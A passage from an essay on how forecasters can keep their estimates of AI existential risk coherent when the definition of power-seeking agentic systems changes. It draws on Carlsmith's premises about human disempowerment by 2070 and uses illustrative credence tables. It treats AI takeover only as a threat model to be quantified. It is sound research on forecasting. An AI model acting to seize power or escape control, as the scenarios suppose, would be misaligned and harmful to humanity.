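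Naming the missing possibilities should help, but the choice of examples matters. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that typical examples made no difference and unusual ones lowered the judged probability. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) also reports conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100 percent. If a forecaster illustrates the danger from weaker systems with only a bizarre accident, she might estimate it lower than if she had given no example, so she should start with the routes she finds most likely.

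None of these experiments involved asking people to redefine a category and forecast again. They make it plausible that forecasters will adjust badly to a new threshold, but don't measure how badly.

### A procedure that survives a new definition

A forecaster can guard against most of these errors by estimating the total risk separately from the chain of premises. Carlsmith thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the premises. He is right in the sense that matters most here, because the overall probability isn't defined in terms of APS systems, so redefining them can't change it.

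It has its own ambiguities, though, such as whether a gradual handover of decisions to obedient machines counts. Carlsmith also notes that if "existential catastrophe" means a large fall in the expected value of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one. A forecaster should therefore decide which cases count before she gives a number. Even a clear question can get a careless answer, so she also needs the premises to show her reasons.

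She could proceed as follows:

1. Write down one reading of the threshold, with a few borderline systems and whether each counts, and keep it in view for all six premises.
2. Estimate total risk directly, preferably before working through the premises, so that their product doesn't influence the answer.
3. Estimate the chain, then add separate amounts for catastrophes in which qualifying systems are responsible but a premise is false, and for catastrophes caused only by systems below the threshold.
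4. Repeat the third step with a different threshold, and find out why any totals disagree.

Suppose the forecaster with the two columns of credences puts total risk at 7 percent. Her first attempt at the rest might look like this:

| Part of total risk | Loose threshold | Strict threshold, first attempt | Strict threshold, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six premises true | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
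| Qualifying systems responsible, but a premise is false | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Only systems below the threshold responsible | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 6.8% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Her first total is 0.9 percentage points too low because she forgot that in-between systems now fall below the threshold. Moving them to the third row restores the total, which is close enough to her direct estimate of 7 percent.

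She shouldn't make the correction automatically. By her figures, there is a 45 percent chance that loose systems will be feasible by 2070 but strict ones won't. If in-between systems cause catastrophes on their own only in those futures, the 0.9-point gap between her estimates implies a 2 percent risk there. If that seems right to her, she can leave both estimates as they are. If she thinks the risk should be 0.2 percent, then in-between systems account for only about 0.1 points, and she has to lower her estimate for the loose threshold, raise the one for the strict threshold, or do both. Averaging 6.8 and 5.9 would hide this choice.

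This check can be run without waiting until 2070. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models give coherent probabilities for single and joint events in the stock market, including returns several years ahead. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose incoherent probabilities lead them to accept it. The same test works for human forecasters, and would have been useful for the superforecasters whose two sets of answers were hard to compare. But it can't show who is right, since Soares and Thorstad could both pass with total risks that differ by a factor of millions.

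### Doing without a cutoff

One could also avoid choosing a threshold altogether, by estimating how the risk changes with the capability of the best systems people can build. Total risk is then the sum, over all the levels that AI might reach by 2070, of the probability of reaching that level and no higher multiplied by the risk if it does. The same forecaster might write:

| Most capable systems feasible by 2070 | Probability | Risk from all AI in those futures | Contribution to total risk |
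|---|---|---|---|
| Below the loose threshold | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Between the two thresholds | 45% | 2% | 0.90% |
| Somewhat above the strict threshold | 30% | 8% | 2.40% |
| Far above the strict threshold | 15% | 23% | 3.45% |

The contributions again add up to about 6.8 percent. If she decides that "agentic AI" needs a stricter definition, she only moves a label, and the probabilities stay the same. Carlsmith and Soares could also use such a table to state how much they think the danger rises from one row to the next.

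But the table treats capability as a single scale, while an APS system must meet three conditions that can vary separately. With four levels each of capability, planning and awareness, the forecaster would need a probability and a risk for each of 64 combinations, and she would be guessing at most of them. Each risk also combines everything that happens after the systems become feasible. Someone who thinks 8 percent is too high can't tell whether he and the forecaster disagree about how hard alignment is or about whether people could regain control. To find out, the two of them would have to break the 8 percent into premises, and then agree on which systems those premises are about.
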